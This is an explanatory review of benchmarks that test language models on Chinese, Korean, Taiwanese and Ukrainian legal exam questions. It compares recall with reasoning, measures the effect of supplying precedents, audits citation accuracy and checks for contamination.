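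Another explanation is that large language models were trained on far more legal text than the 2019 programs. The JEC-QA paper attributes those programs' difficulty with KD questions to the rarity of legal terms in their training data. Training on textbooks and statutes exposes a model to many of those terms, often next to their definitions. The training data may also include JEC-QA questions and some of their answers, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and much of it came from websites. Li, Chen and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their own training texts but do not report checking them for JEC-QA questions.

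The LegalOne models provide a rough test of the legal-text explanation, because they share a starting point with the ordinary Qwen3 models. Their training began with about 100 billion tokens of text, 60 per cent of it legal. If legal text mainly helped with definitions, their lead on KD over CA should be larger than that of the ordinary models. But at the 8B size, the legal model scored 15 points higher than the ordinary one on KD and 21 points higher on CA, which cut the lead from 7.7 to 1.7 points. The lead also shrank at the 1.7B size, though it grew slightly at 4B.

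This doesn't rule out the explanation, because training on legal text was only the first stage. The LegalOne models then learned from worked legal reasoning and practised on case-analysis questions with 16 options each. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the stages separately but published only the average of the KD and CA scores. For the 8B model, that average rose from 56.4 per cent before the final stage, which included the case questions, to 62.4 per cent after it. Separate KD and CA scores at each stage would show whether the practice on cases closed the gap.

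Finally, a program can answer some case questions by matching words in the story to a crime. This helps with CA questions, so it cannot produce a KD lead, but it could explain why the 2019 programs did relatively well on cases. As models learned more law, their KD scores could then overtake their CA scores. Researchers could test this by changing one decisive fact. In the birthday case, moving the crime to the next day would change the answer, but a model that relies on the words "stole" and "killed" would answer both versions the same way. None of the published KD and CA scores includes results on such pairs.

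The scores are clear evidence against only one of these explanations, the mix of question formats. They cannot separate the effects of legal text, practice on cases and giveaway facts, because all three changed along with the models.

### Testing recall and reasoning separately

Both question types test memory and application together. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separated these abilities more cleanly by testing ten general-purpose models on the text of statutes and then on court cases.

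The recall test uses all 306 Chinese national statutes, including older versions, split into 64,849 entries. In one task, the model is given a passage and the version of the law it comes from, and must supply the article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. In the other, it is given the numbers and must supply the text.

Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, named the right article most often, 58.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed at about 56 per cent, and Qwen-2.5-Max was fourth at 24.1 per cent. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy fell by about two thirds when the paragraph number also had to be right. Doubao was also the best at reciting, scoring 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the official wording, against 0.25 for the next model and 0.02 for GPT-4o.

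Some errors would be hard for a user to notice. When Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which forbids pedestrians to climb over road barriers, it recited Article 62 first and merged the two into one. It also quoted outdated versions of other laws. OpenAI's o1 often declined to answer, so its low score partly reflects caution.

The reasoning test uses 254 guiding cases, which China's Supreme People's Court publishes as models for other courts. One concerns a shipment of palm oil insured against "all risks". After a dispute between the shipowner and the charterer, the ship disappeared with the oil, and the Chinese authorities later caught it smuggling. The policy covered losses from "external causes", so a court had to decide whether the loss had such a cause. For each case, the model receives the facts and the disputed question and writes an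 analysis. An LLM judge scores the analysis out of 100 by comparing it with the court's reasoning.

| Model | Case reasoning (out of 100) | Rank in naming articles |
|---|---:|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.8 | Below fourth |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | Third |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.1 | Second |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.5 | Below fourth |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 76.8 | Fourth |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 76.0 | Below fourth |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 71.5 | First |
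| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 70.3 | Below fourth |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | Below fourth |
| o1 | 54.9 | Below fourth |

Doubao recalled the statutes best but came seventh in case reasoning. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reasoned best but named the right article less than a quarter of the time. It may be able to apply a rule without being able to cite its number, as many lawyers can. The judge also marked how accurately each analysis used the law, giving Doubao 14.2 out of 20 and Qwen-2.5-Max 16.5, so reciting an article on request is evidently a different skill from recognising when the facts call for it.

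Across the ten models, the correlation between case reasoning and recall was 0.61 for articles, 0.70 for paragraphs and 0.68 for subparagraphs (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Xu and colleagues conclude that legal knowledge is necessary for good reasoning but not sufficient. They also take the higher figure for paragraphs as a sign that precise recall helps more. Ten models are too few to support that second claim. With so small a sample, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.70 is not evidence that precise recall helps more. The claim that knowledge is necessary should also be treated with caution, because Gemini did well despite poor recall of article numbers.

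The grading has weaknesses as well. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers for the scores in the table and also came first. Xu and colleagues repeated the grading with DeepSeek-R1, which ranked all ten models in the same order, with Gemini above DeepSeek-R1. This makes it less likely that Gemini came first simply by favouring its own answers. They also compared the LLM grades with those of three legal experts and found a correlation of 0.82, but on only 20 cases. The guiding cases are public, so a model may have been trained on the court's reasoning.

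### Interpreting a gap between KD and CA scores

A model can apply the law well and still score lower on CA questions than on KD questions. Suppose a model knows 78 per cent of the rules in an examination and never makes a mistake in applying them. If each KD question depends on one rule, it will get 78 per cent right. If each CA question depends on two unrelated rules, it will know both rules for only 61 per cent of the questions (0.78 × 0.78). This 17-point gap is larger than any in the LegalOne table. A model that reasons poorly can have a small gap, because giveaway facts can raise its CA score.

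The gap is more useful for comparing models that answered the same questions under the same conditions. GPT-5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o on KD questions and 20 points higher on CA questions, so its improvement went beyond better recall of definitions. But the scores don't show whether GPT-5 knows more of the rules that decide cases or applies them better. A researcher could test this by giving both models the deciding rules along with the facts. GPT-4o would catch up if its main problem was not knowing the rules, and stay well behind if it was worse at applying them.

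## The Korean bar examination with the precedents supplied

Giving a model the law that decides a question helps show whether it failed because it did not know the law or because it applied the law badly. *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) compares 31 models' answers to Korean bar examination questions closed-book and with the precedents (earlier court decisions) that expert solutions cite. With the precedents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, rose from 66.1 to 89.3 per cent on multiple choice, but only from 60.5 to 74.9 per cent on essays.

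### How the benchmark works

The multiple-choice part of the KCL benchmark has 283 five-option questions from the 2024 and 2025 papers. Those papers had 300 questions in total, and the researchers kept the ones whose expert commentary cites at least one precedent. They looked up the decisions with the search engine of LBox, a Korean legal technology company where they did most of the work, and collected 1,103 precedents, or 3.9 per question. The average precedent has about 4,600 tokens, so a model has to read about 18,000 tokens of court decisions per question.

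The essay part has 169 case questions from the 2021 to 2025 papers, with 550 precedents. In one question, a man suffers 9 million won of damage when a friend assaults him. He sues in April 2022, and the dispute is still going on in June 2024. The question is only what judgment the court should give, but a good answer has to explain that the three-year limitation period ended on May 1, 2023, and that suing for a specified part of the damages does not stop that period from running for the rest. If the man sued for only part of the money and asked for the rest in June 2024, he was too late to claim the rest.

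Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, turned the expert solutions into rubrics with 2,739 points, about 16 per question. Three Korean lawyers checked 744 of the points and corrected 13. The same model then graded the answers, and its grades broadly matched those of lawyers, though less closely on the questions worth the most marks. The researchers divided each question's official marks equally among its rubric points, so a point about a minor detail earns as much as the decisive point in the same question.

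### How many errors the precedents remove

A rise of 20 points means more for a model that starts at 70 per cent than for one that starts at 30, because the first has fewer errors left to remove. A fairer measure is the share of errors that disappear:

share removed = (score with precedents − score without) / (100 − score without)

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 33.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions wrong without the precedents and 10.7 per cent wrong with them. Its errors fell by 68 per cent, from about 96 questions to about 30. This is a net figure, since the precedents may also have led the model to change some right answers to wrong ones.

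On the essays, the model lost 39.5 per cent of the marks without the precedents and 25.1 per cent with them, so it recovered 36 per cent of the lost marks (14.4 of 39.5 percentage points).

Supplying the precedents raised GPT-5's multiple-choice score from 53.9 to 84.2 per cent, removing 66 per cent of its errors and narrowing Gemini's lead from 12 points to 5. GPT-5's essay score rose from 57.5 to 72.8 per cent, recovering 36 per cent of the lost marks. Measured by the share of errors removed and marks recovered, the two models benefited to almost the same extent.

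Oh and colleagues grouped the models by size and by whether their makers had trained them to reason, meaning to work through a problem in words before answering. The table gives each group's average.

| Group | Multiple choice, without → with (%) | Errors removed (%) | Essays, without → with (%) | Lost marks recovered (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large reasoning (9 models) | 51.2 → 81.7 | 63 | 46.2 → 64.6 | 34 |
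| Small reasoning (7) | 37.5 → 70.6 | 53 | 35.0 → 56.1 | 32 |
| Large general (8) | 43.3 → 70.7 | 48 | 33.4 → 53.8 | 31 |
| Small general (7) | 28.9 → 47.9 | 27 | 20.0 → 39.7 | 25 |

Guessing does not explain the difference between the formats. A blind guess on a five-option question is right 20 per cent of the time, so some correct answers were probably luck. But correcting for this increases the errors with and without precedents by the same factor, so the share of errors that the precedents removed stays the same.

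Part of the difference may come from the multiple-choice options. One question asks which of five statements about confiscation is wrong, and each statement describes a rule or its result. A model that has the relevant decisions can check each statement against them, much as a reader of JEC-QA could answer many questions by matching words. An essay question has no such statements, so the model has to decide which issues matter, put them in order and apply the law on each one to the facts, and it loses marks for anything it leaves out.

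The rubrics also favour one way of answering, because they were based on the expert solutions. Those solutions scored 99.2 per cent when the researchers graded them, so almost all the marks are attainable, but a sound answer that took a different approach could miss several points. Gemini may have lost some of its missing 25 per cent this way rather than through mistakes about the law.

Twenty of the 31 models pass the human threshold of 68.7 per cent used by Oh and colleagues on multiple choice when given the precedents, and none passes without them. That threshold equals 103 correct answers out of 150, but *AI, 변호사시험 객관식 만점 받았다…수석보다 높아* (현, 2026) puts the pass line for the 2025 paper at 96, or 64 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's closed-book score is just above that lower line. Closed-book scores are also a better comparison with human candidates, who do not get a file of the relevant decisions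 with each question.

### Why small reasoning models catch up

On multiple choice, the small reasoning models were 5.8 points behind the large general ones without precedents and 0.1 points behind with them. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models remember more law from training, while reasoning models are better at using law they are given. Supplying the precedents removes much of the larger models' advantage, while the reasoning models keep theirs. On essays, which depend more on building an argument, the small reasoning models were slightly ahead even without the precedents.

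Supplying the precedents widened GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o on multiple choice from 10.6 to 20.4 points. On essays the lead hardly changed, going from 33.2 to 30.8 points. Missing precedents were therefore not GPT-4o's main problem, at least in Korean law. It was worse than GPT-5 at working out the answer from the decisions, whether because it reasoned less well or because it had trouble with such long documents.

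But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning training, and so do the groups. The label "small" is also imprecise, because for models of undisclosed size it means only the smaller product in a family, which is why Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as small.

Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B allow a closer comparison because they are the same size and from the same family. With the precedents supplied, the reasoning version rose from 41.5 to 76.9 per cent on multiple choice and the general version from 40.9 to 74.2. The final difference of 2.7 points on 283 questions could easily be chance. On essays they scored 63.9 and 63.0 respectively. This pair provides little evidence that reasoning training by itself makes a model much better at using precedents, and some of the group difference probably comes from the particular models in each group.

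### Models trained for Korean

South Korean companies have built several models with extra training in Korean, and some did well without the precedents. On multiple choice, SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 scored 49.1 per cent, the highest of the large general models and ahead of GPT-4.1. With the precedents, it scored 71.3 per cent but fell to fifth of eight. Oh and colleagues conclude that such models know more Korean law but reason less well from the documents they receive.

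| Model | Multiple-choice gain (points) | Group's average gain | Essay gain (points) | Group's average gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A.X 4.0 (SK Telecom) | 22.2 | 27.4 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| HCX SEED Think 14B (Naver) | 26.3 | 33.1 | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| Exaone 4.0 32B (LG) | 35.9 | 33.1 | 14.9 | 21.1 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B (Kakao) | 18.1 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 19.7 |

A model may gain less from the supplied precedents because it can already recall them, so a smaller gain is not necessarily a weakness. The final score is better evidence, because a model that reasons as well as the others should score at least as high once the precedents are supplied. A.X 4.0 did not, although it was only 2.9 points behind the best model in its group on multiple choice.

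The pattern also has exceptions. Exaone gained more than its group's average on multiple choice, and Kanana gained more on essays than any of the other 30 models. HCX SEED Think is hard to judge because the researchers had to cut precedents that were too long for it. Four models with such mixed results are not enough to establish that training in Korean reduces a model's reasoning ability.

### What the precedents give away

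The precedents contain more than the legal rule, so the multiple-choice results do not quite show that about two thirds of the strongest models' errors came from not knowing the law. That is the simplest reading of the results, and Oh and colleagues roughly adopt it when they write that errors without the precedents "largely reflect missing knowledge".

The question in the assault case does not mention that a claim can expire, so a candidate would have to notice that issue in the facts. One of the supplied precedents covers how far a lawsuit stops the limitation period from running. A model that reads it learns both the rule and that time limits are at issue. Another precedent, on changing a claim on appeal, points to a further issue. The expert who wrote the solution had already identified these issues, so the marks a model regains with the precedents may be ones it had lost by not knowing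 the law, by missing the issues, or both.

A model may also know a rule but fail to think of it. Someone who overlooked time limits in the assault case might explain them correctly if asked. On KCL, this person would look the same as someone who had never heard of time limits.

Researchers could separate these explanations by collecting a third set of answers, giving the model only the names of the issues, such as "time limits" and "partial claims". If the model then recovered most of the lost marks, it knew the law but had missed the issues. If it recovered few this way but many more with the precedents, it lacked the rules. Researchers could also mix the right precedents with decisions on similar but irrelevant issues, so that a precedent's inclusion would no longer show that it was relevant.

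The remaining errors may reflect missing knowledge of statutes as well as faulty reasoning. KCL supplies precedents but not a separate set of statutes, and a decision may not quote every article needed to answer a question. Supplying the articles too, as researchers have done with Japanese questions, would remove that possible gap.

Six of the 31 models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, received truncated precedents. The truncation probably matters more on essays, where the longest precedent has 749,580 tokens, than on multiple choice, where the longest has 13,833. The scores are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on multiple choice with and without precedents. On essays, it led by 1.9 points without precedents but trailed by 3.3 with them. DeepSeek-R1 likewise fell behind DeepSeek-V3, which is not trained as a reasoning model, only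 on essays with precedents. The truncation does not affect the main comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, because both received the full texts.

### When a program has to find the law

An earlier Korean study, *Developing a Pragmatic Benchmark for Assessing Korean Legal Language Understanding* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), found that supplying legal texts made little difference. Its benchmark, KBL, includes the bar examination's multiple-choice papers from 2012 to 2024. The researchers used a search program to look through 150,000 court decisions and a collection of statutes and local ordinances, instead of choosing precedents for each question.

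GPT-4 averaged 48.1 per cent across the three subjects of the 2024 exam closed-book, 50.9 per cent with precedents from the search, 49.3 with statutes and 49.7 with both. With precedents, it answered about six more of the 150 questions correctly, gaining about six in civil law and one in criminal law and losing one in public law. Some models did worse with the search results. With both statutes and precedents, Claude 3 Opus fell from 41.0 to 32.1 per cent and Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 33.5 to 18.8, which is below the 24 per cent expected from always choosing the most common answer.

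Both studies tested the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their results can be compared fairly directly. Its subject average on KBL's 2024 paper was 42.5 per cent closed-book and 46.2 with the search results, a gain of 3.7 points. On KCL's questions from 2024 and 2025, its score rose from 45.1 to 70.8 with the precedents supplied, a gain of 25.7 points, even though the researchers had to cut some of the precedents. The model could evidently use the right decisions when it had them. In KBL, the search probably failed to find them or buried them among others.

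The search used BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The query was the exam question itself. A five-option question may involve several rules, so a decision that settles one option can share few words with the full question. *LRAGE* (2025), which presents a tool for testing legal retrieval, also notes that KBL did not use a reranker, which is a second program that re-sorts the search results by relevance.

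Kim and colleagues also divided the 2024 questions into 56 about rules and 94 that require applying the law to a case, similar to JEC-QA's KD and CA questions. Precedents from the search clearly helped GPT-4 with rule questions in civil and criminal law. They did not help with application questions in civil law and helped only slightly in criminal law. In public law they did not help with either type. Criminal law had only four rule questions, so the civil-law results, from 29 rule and 41 application questions, are better evidence.

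This may again have more to do with the search than with reasoning. A question about a rule often uses the same legal terms as the decision that states it, but a case question describes events in everyday words, and a search for those words may return decisions about similar events but different law. Kim and colleagues did not supply the right precedents by hand, so their results don't show whether the search failed or the model failed to apply what the search found. KCL's precedents could help distinguish the two. Its dataset page, Hugging Face's *KCL*, recommends using them to establish the best score a model could reach with a perfect search.

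Search systems have improved since then. SuperLawyer, a Korean legal AI service that combines several language models with a database of 5.3 million precedents and a publisher's law books, got 111 of 150 multiple-choice questions right on the 2025 paper in March of that year and 123 in May. In June 2026 its maker announced that it had answered all 150 questions on the 2026 paper correctly, as 현 reports. That was worth 375 marks, while the best human candidate got 360. The following month, a second company, JuriSupport, announced the same score for a model with a legal research tool, according to Edaily's *쥬리서포트 리걸테크 AI, 변호사시험 선택형 150문항서 '만점'* (2026).

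These systems had to find the law as well as use it, which makes the result stronger than a high KCL score with the precedents supplied. But SuperLawyer's makers changed the database, the search and the models together, so it is unclear from the score which change mattered. There are also no errors on the paper to study.

### Law that is out of date or incomplete

Every precedent in KCL comes from an expert solution, so a model can assume it is relevant. A lawyer can't assume this about a search result, because a later court may have overturned the decision or the result may include only part of the law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests models on such problems with 479 four-option questions drawn from Korean court decisions and legal aid consultations, not from the bar examination.

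In 100 of the questions, the model receives the result of a case and a description of how the law later changed, and must choose the dates on which the same result would have been possible. One case concerns a doctor convicted of performing an abortion. The Constitutional Court first upheld the abortion law but later ruled against it, and the provisions then lost their force retroactively. The conviction would have been possible if the abortion and the trial both took place before the first ruling, but not if both took place after the second.

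| Model and reasoning effort | Old law governs (%) | New law governs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5, low | 42.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5, medium | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0 | 82.0 |

GPT-5 scored 5.3 per cent, so far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing that it must have been choosing wrong dates systematically. More reasoning helped a lot at first, but GPT-5 stopped improving on old-law cases at medium effort. The pattern resembles the Chinese results of Huang and colleagues, whose models also tended to apply newer law. The Korean prompt, however, describes the change, so a model cannot fail simply because it has never heard of it. For the same reason, the test does not show whether a model would notice an overturned precedent without warning.

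Another 100 questions ask why the courts' conclusions changed. The choices are a change in social attitudes, in the text of the law, in precedent, or in factual conditions such as technology. Models were often bad at recognising a change in precedent. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 identified 53.9 per cent of these cases and Gemini 3 Flash 44.9 per cent, although there were only 26 such cases.

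Some of the labels are debatable. In one example, courts first hesitated to recognise rape within a continuing marriage and later upheld a husband's conviction. Changing attitudes to marriage may well have led the courts to change their interpretation, but the benchmark accepts only the most direct cause, so a model that named the change in attitudes would be marked wrong.

The remaining 279 questions test whether a model can detect when the supplied law is insufficient. In one, a worker asks whether he can claim his unpaid retirement pay at any time now that his former employer is bankrupt. The prompt supplies an article under which "estate claims" are payable at any time, but not the article that defines an estate claim. The correct response is to request the definition, rather than choose an irrelevant article or answer that nothing more is needed.

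When the prompt contained all the necessary law, GPT-5 at low effort correctly said that nothing was missing 97.3 per cent of the time. When part of the law was missing, it chose the missing article 65.1 per cent of the time. At minimal effort its scores were 88.5 and 71.7 per cent, so more reasoning made it worse at identifying missing law. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models fill the gap from memory and then treat the supplied law as complete. To test this, they put unrelated Chinese legal questions before the prompt, hoping to make GPT-5 rely less on memory. Its score on incomplete law rose by up to 4.4 points at low effort, while random characters made almost no difference.

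The scores also fit a simpler explanation: reasoning makes a model more likely to answer that nothing more is needed, which would raise its score when the law is complete and lower it when an article is missing. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Its reasoning version scored 87.8 per cent when the law was complete, against 32.7 per cent for the ordinary version, but 65.4 per cent against 75.7 per cent when part of the law was missing. The 279 questions come from only 22 consultations, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the smaller difference.

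## Right answers with the wrong law in the Taiwanese bar examination

A model can choose the right option in an examination question but cite the wrong law, and a benchmark that counts only correct options will still mark the answer as correct. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, measured how often this happens on Taiwan's bar examination. In criminal law, between 24 and 42 per cent of responses, depending on the model, were right but did not cite the governing provision, the article that decides the question.

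### How the audit worked

Liao took 240 four-option questions from the 2022 and 2025 exam papers, half on civil law and half on criminal law, each describing a case. Excluding two civil-law questions with defects in the extracted text left 238. Liao took the correct answers and governing provisions from two commercial solution manuals and checked them against the government's database of laws.

Four models answered every question five times: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash. The prompt called for step-by-step reasoning but did not mention citations. The models still cited articles in 71 to 96 per cent of their civil-law responses. A program then compared the cited articles with the governing provision, and one match was enough, however many other articles the response cited.

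*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a larger Taiwanese benchmark, includes an inheritance question that shows how a model can give the right answer but cite the wrong law. A widower gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other son 1.5 million to open a shop. He dies leaving 3 million in cash. How much does the first son inherit? Article 1173 of the Civil Code adds gifts for a marriage, a separate household or a business back into the estate, but not gifts for study. The estate is therefore 4.5 million, and each son's share is 2.25 million. The second son has already received 1.5 million of his share, so the first son gets 2.25 million of the cash.

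The table gives an invented reply for each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Cites the governing provision | Does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "Article 1173 adds only the shop money to the estate, so he gets 2.25 million." | "Sons inherit equally under Article 1141, and the shop money counts towards his brother's share, so he gets 2.25 million." |
| Wrong answer | "Article 1173 adds both gifts to the estate, so he gets 1.5 million." | "Sons inherit equally under Article 1141, so he gets half the cash, 1.5 million." |

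The reply at the top right applies the correct rule and cites a real, relevant article, but the audit would still count its citation as a miss.

### What the models cited

The next table divides each model's responses among these outcomes. It also separates right answers that cite only other provisions from right answers that cite nothing.

| Model and subject | Right, governing provision (%) | Right, only other provisions (%) | Right, no citation (%) | Wrong, governing provision (%) | Wrong, without it (%) |
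|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, criminal | 21.6 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama, criminal | 18.5 | 18.0 | 9.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, criminal | 17.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen, criminal | 44.8 | 21.8 | 2.2 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemma, civil | 8.2 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 2.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama, civil | 2.0 | 28.0 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, civil | 4.4 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 59.2 |
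| Qwen, civil | 41.1 | 32.1 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 13.2 |

In criminal law, 24.0 to 42.4 per cent of responses were correct but did not cite the governing provision, and 15.2 to 21.7 per cent cited it but were wrong. Most of the correct responses that did not cite the provision cited something else. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen almost always did so, while Gemma and Llama cited nothing in about a third of these cases.

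The table also shows that, in criminal law, the models cited the governing provision about as often in wrong answers as in right ones. Llama cited it in 40 per cent of both. The figures for right and wrong answers were 65 and 67 per cent for Qwen, 39 and 36 for GPT-4o-mini, and 34 and 42 for Gemma. One possible reason is that the facts often make the relevant crime and its article obvious, while the right option depends on a detail such as whether the attempt was complete.

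Qwen gave the right answer and cited the governing provision in 44.8 per cent of its criminal-law responses. Most of these (38.8 per cent of the total) also cited other provisions, which could make the correct citation hard for a reader to use.

Gemma's answers to one civil-law question show how arbitrary the citations can be. The governing provision was Article 1146, on claims to recover an inheritance. Gemma chose the right option in all five runs but never cited that article. Its 15 citations were mostly to the parts of the Code on guardianship, households and family councils. When Liao compared the five runs in pairs, seven of the ten pairs had no article in common.

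### Asking for the law, and letting the models leave it out

Liao also removed the options and asked the models to name up to three provisions that applied to the core issue. Gemma named the governing provision for 6.8 per cent of the civil-law questions, although it had picked the right option for 71.3 per cent. Counting some of these misses may be unfair, since facts without options can raise several issues. Qwen named the governing provision for 42.4 per cent. When Qwen picked the right option, it left out the governing provision 23 per cent of the time if it had named it in this test, and 64 per cent of the time if it had not.

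In another test, Liao asked GPT-4o-mini for the text of each civil-law article. Its replies expressed uncertainty about every one, although it had included article numbers in 89.7 per cent of its civil-law responses.

Liao then added a sentence to the original prompt for the civil-law questions, telling the models that they could reason without an article number if they were unsure of it. For Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, the share of responses with an article number fell from between 71 and 90 per cent to about 5 per cent, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen's share fell from 96.4 to 57.3 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 74.7 to 72.4 per cent. Most of the responses that no longer cited a number still used phrases such as "under the Civil Code".

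The first three models therefore did not need to write an article number to reach their answers. They may have learned the rules without the numbers, or they may have chosen an option on other grounds and added a citation because legal explanations usually have one. Accuracy would be the same in both cases.

A more direct test is to change the legal authority and see whether the answer changes too. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) did this with human rights cases instead of examination questions. Swapping the authority changed Llama-3.1-8B's verdict in 58.6 per cent of cases and Qwen3-14B's in 31.0 per cent. Both the models and the samples were small, and the margin of error on the Qwen3-14B figure runs from about 14 to 48 per cent.

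### What the right option is evidence of

Some right answers are lucky guesses. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among four options, then GPT-4o-mini, which scored 37.1 per cent on the civil-law questions, knew about 16 per cent of the answers and guessed another 21 per cent correctly, so more than half of its right answers were lucky. On the same assumption, guessing accounts for only about 10 of Gemma's 71.3 percentage points, so it can explain only a small part of the 63.1 per cent of Gemma's responses that were right without the governing provision.

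A model can also eliminate options. The choices in the inheritance question are 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.5 million. Someone who knows only that the shop money counts against the shopkeeper's share can see that the other son must get more than half the cash, which leaves two options and an even chance of guessing right.

Sound legal reasoning by elimination can look like a failure in the audit. Liao defined the governing provision as the one that applies most directly to the correct option. A model can justify its answer by citing the article that each of the other three options contradicts, without mentioning the governing provision.

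A model may also have learned a rule without its number, as many lawyers have, so a missing number in a closed-book response is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule. A wrong number does more harm because it looks just like a right one. Among Gemma's civil-law responses with at least one citation, those that cited the governing provision averaged 2.34 citations and those that didn't averaged 2.27, so a reader could not tell them apart by the number of citations.

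Examiners who mark written answers can give separate credit for the reasons. Nagl distinguishes a correct result that rests on the authority from one given without it. Under the Thai Bar Council's marking rule, translated in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), the right result with unusable reasons gets 0 or 1 mark out of 10, while the wrong result with good reasons gets 2 to 4. The rule dates from 2014 and is still in use, according to *NitiBench+* (2026). Multiple-choice marking would give full marks for the right result and none for the wrong one, regardless of the reasons.

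The percentages in Liao's audit depend on the models and the matching method. All four models are small or older, and Qwen's much better citations suggest that a stronger model might have fewer mismatches. The matching is strict because it accepts only one governing provision, although Liao acknowledges that several may support an answer. It is also lenient because a model that lists five articles gets credit if one is right. Lawyers could reduce both problems by listing every acceptable provision for each question and checking whether the cited text supports the chosen option.

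### Newer models on TW-LegalBench

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, including some much stronger ones, on three kinds of Taiwanese material. The 16,493 single-answer questions come from official examinations held between 2020 and 2024 in 18 professional fields, including the police and the civil service, so accuracy on them is not a bar examination score. The 117 essay questions come from the examinations for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. The third kind of material is a set of 14,325 criminal judgments. For 535 of these, each model received the facts and had to give the outcome and cite the applicable provisions.

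| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Essay points fully correct (of 580) | Citations that match the judgment (%) | Citations of provisions that do not exist (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0 | 160 | 5.7 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7 | 166 | 2.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9 | 160 | 3.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 115 | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 52 | 2.0 | 24.3 |
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 44.9 | 5 | 9.9 | 15.1 |

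Llama-Taiwan-8B was the best of these six models at citing but the worst on both the multiple-choice questions and the essays. It has extra training on Taiwanese text, and Chen and colleagues infer that it had memorised many court judgments. The essays also separated some models that scored similarly on multiple choice. Qwen3-235B was only 3 points ahead of GPT-4o on multiple choice but got more than twice as many essay points fully right.

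The citation scores are not comparable with Liao's. Chen and colleagues extracted citations down to the paragraph and subparagraph, so a model may lose credit for citing the right article but the wrong paragraph. A judgment also cites provisions on sentencing and procedure that an examination question would leave out.

On the essays, five models reached the pass threshold for lawyers, with Qwen3-235B scoring highest, but none reached the threshold for judges and prosecutors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the models' answers using the official marking points, while people had graded the human candidates. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against using the comparison to decide whether models outperform law graduates.

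All 13 models got the inheritance question wrong. Eleven chose 1.5 million and two chose 0.75 million. Adding both gifts to the estate gives 1.5 million, but so does ignoring both, so the chosen option does not show which mistake a model made. The question is one of 290 that every model got wrong. Most of these concern obscure laws, such as the one that establishes the National Palace Museum, and those from the Civil Code mostly require calculating an inheritance or a time limit.

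The scores show little sign of contamination. GPT-4o scored 66.1 per cent on the 2024 questions and between 65.7 and 67.1 per cent on those from each earlier year. If it had memorised the older papers, it should have scored lower on the newest one.

### Hiding the question

If a model can rule out options without using the facts, it may be able to answer without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tests this with 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published for appellate court candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options and picked the right one 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

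One of these questions is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor" everyday transactions, and a wrong one is "various" everyday transactions. Anyone who knows the Civil Code can recognise the right option as the Code's wording without reading the question.

Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku could usually answer with the question hidden, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5 per cent of these right without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3 per cent, while most other models did little better than chance. GPT-5.6 also scored 78.9 per cent on a sample of the removed items, and the two results together imply about 60 per cent for the whole bank. When it could read the questions, it scored about 96 per cent. Much of that score could therefore come from recognising true statements of law, which requires legal knowledge but not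 applying the law to facts.

The question bank has been public since July 2024, so a model might also have memorised it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4 per cent, but neither had done better on those items when the question was hidden. Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6.

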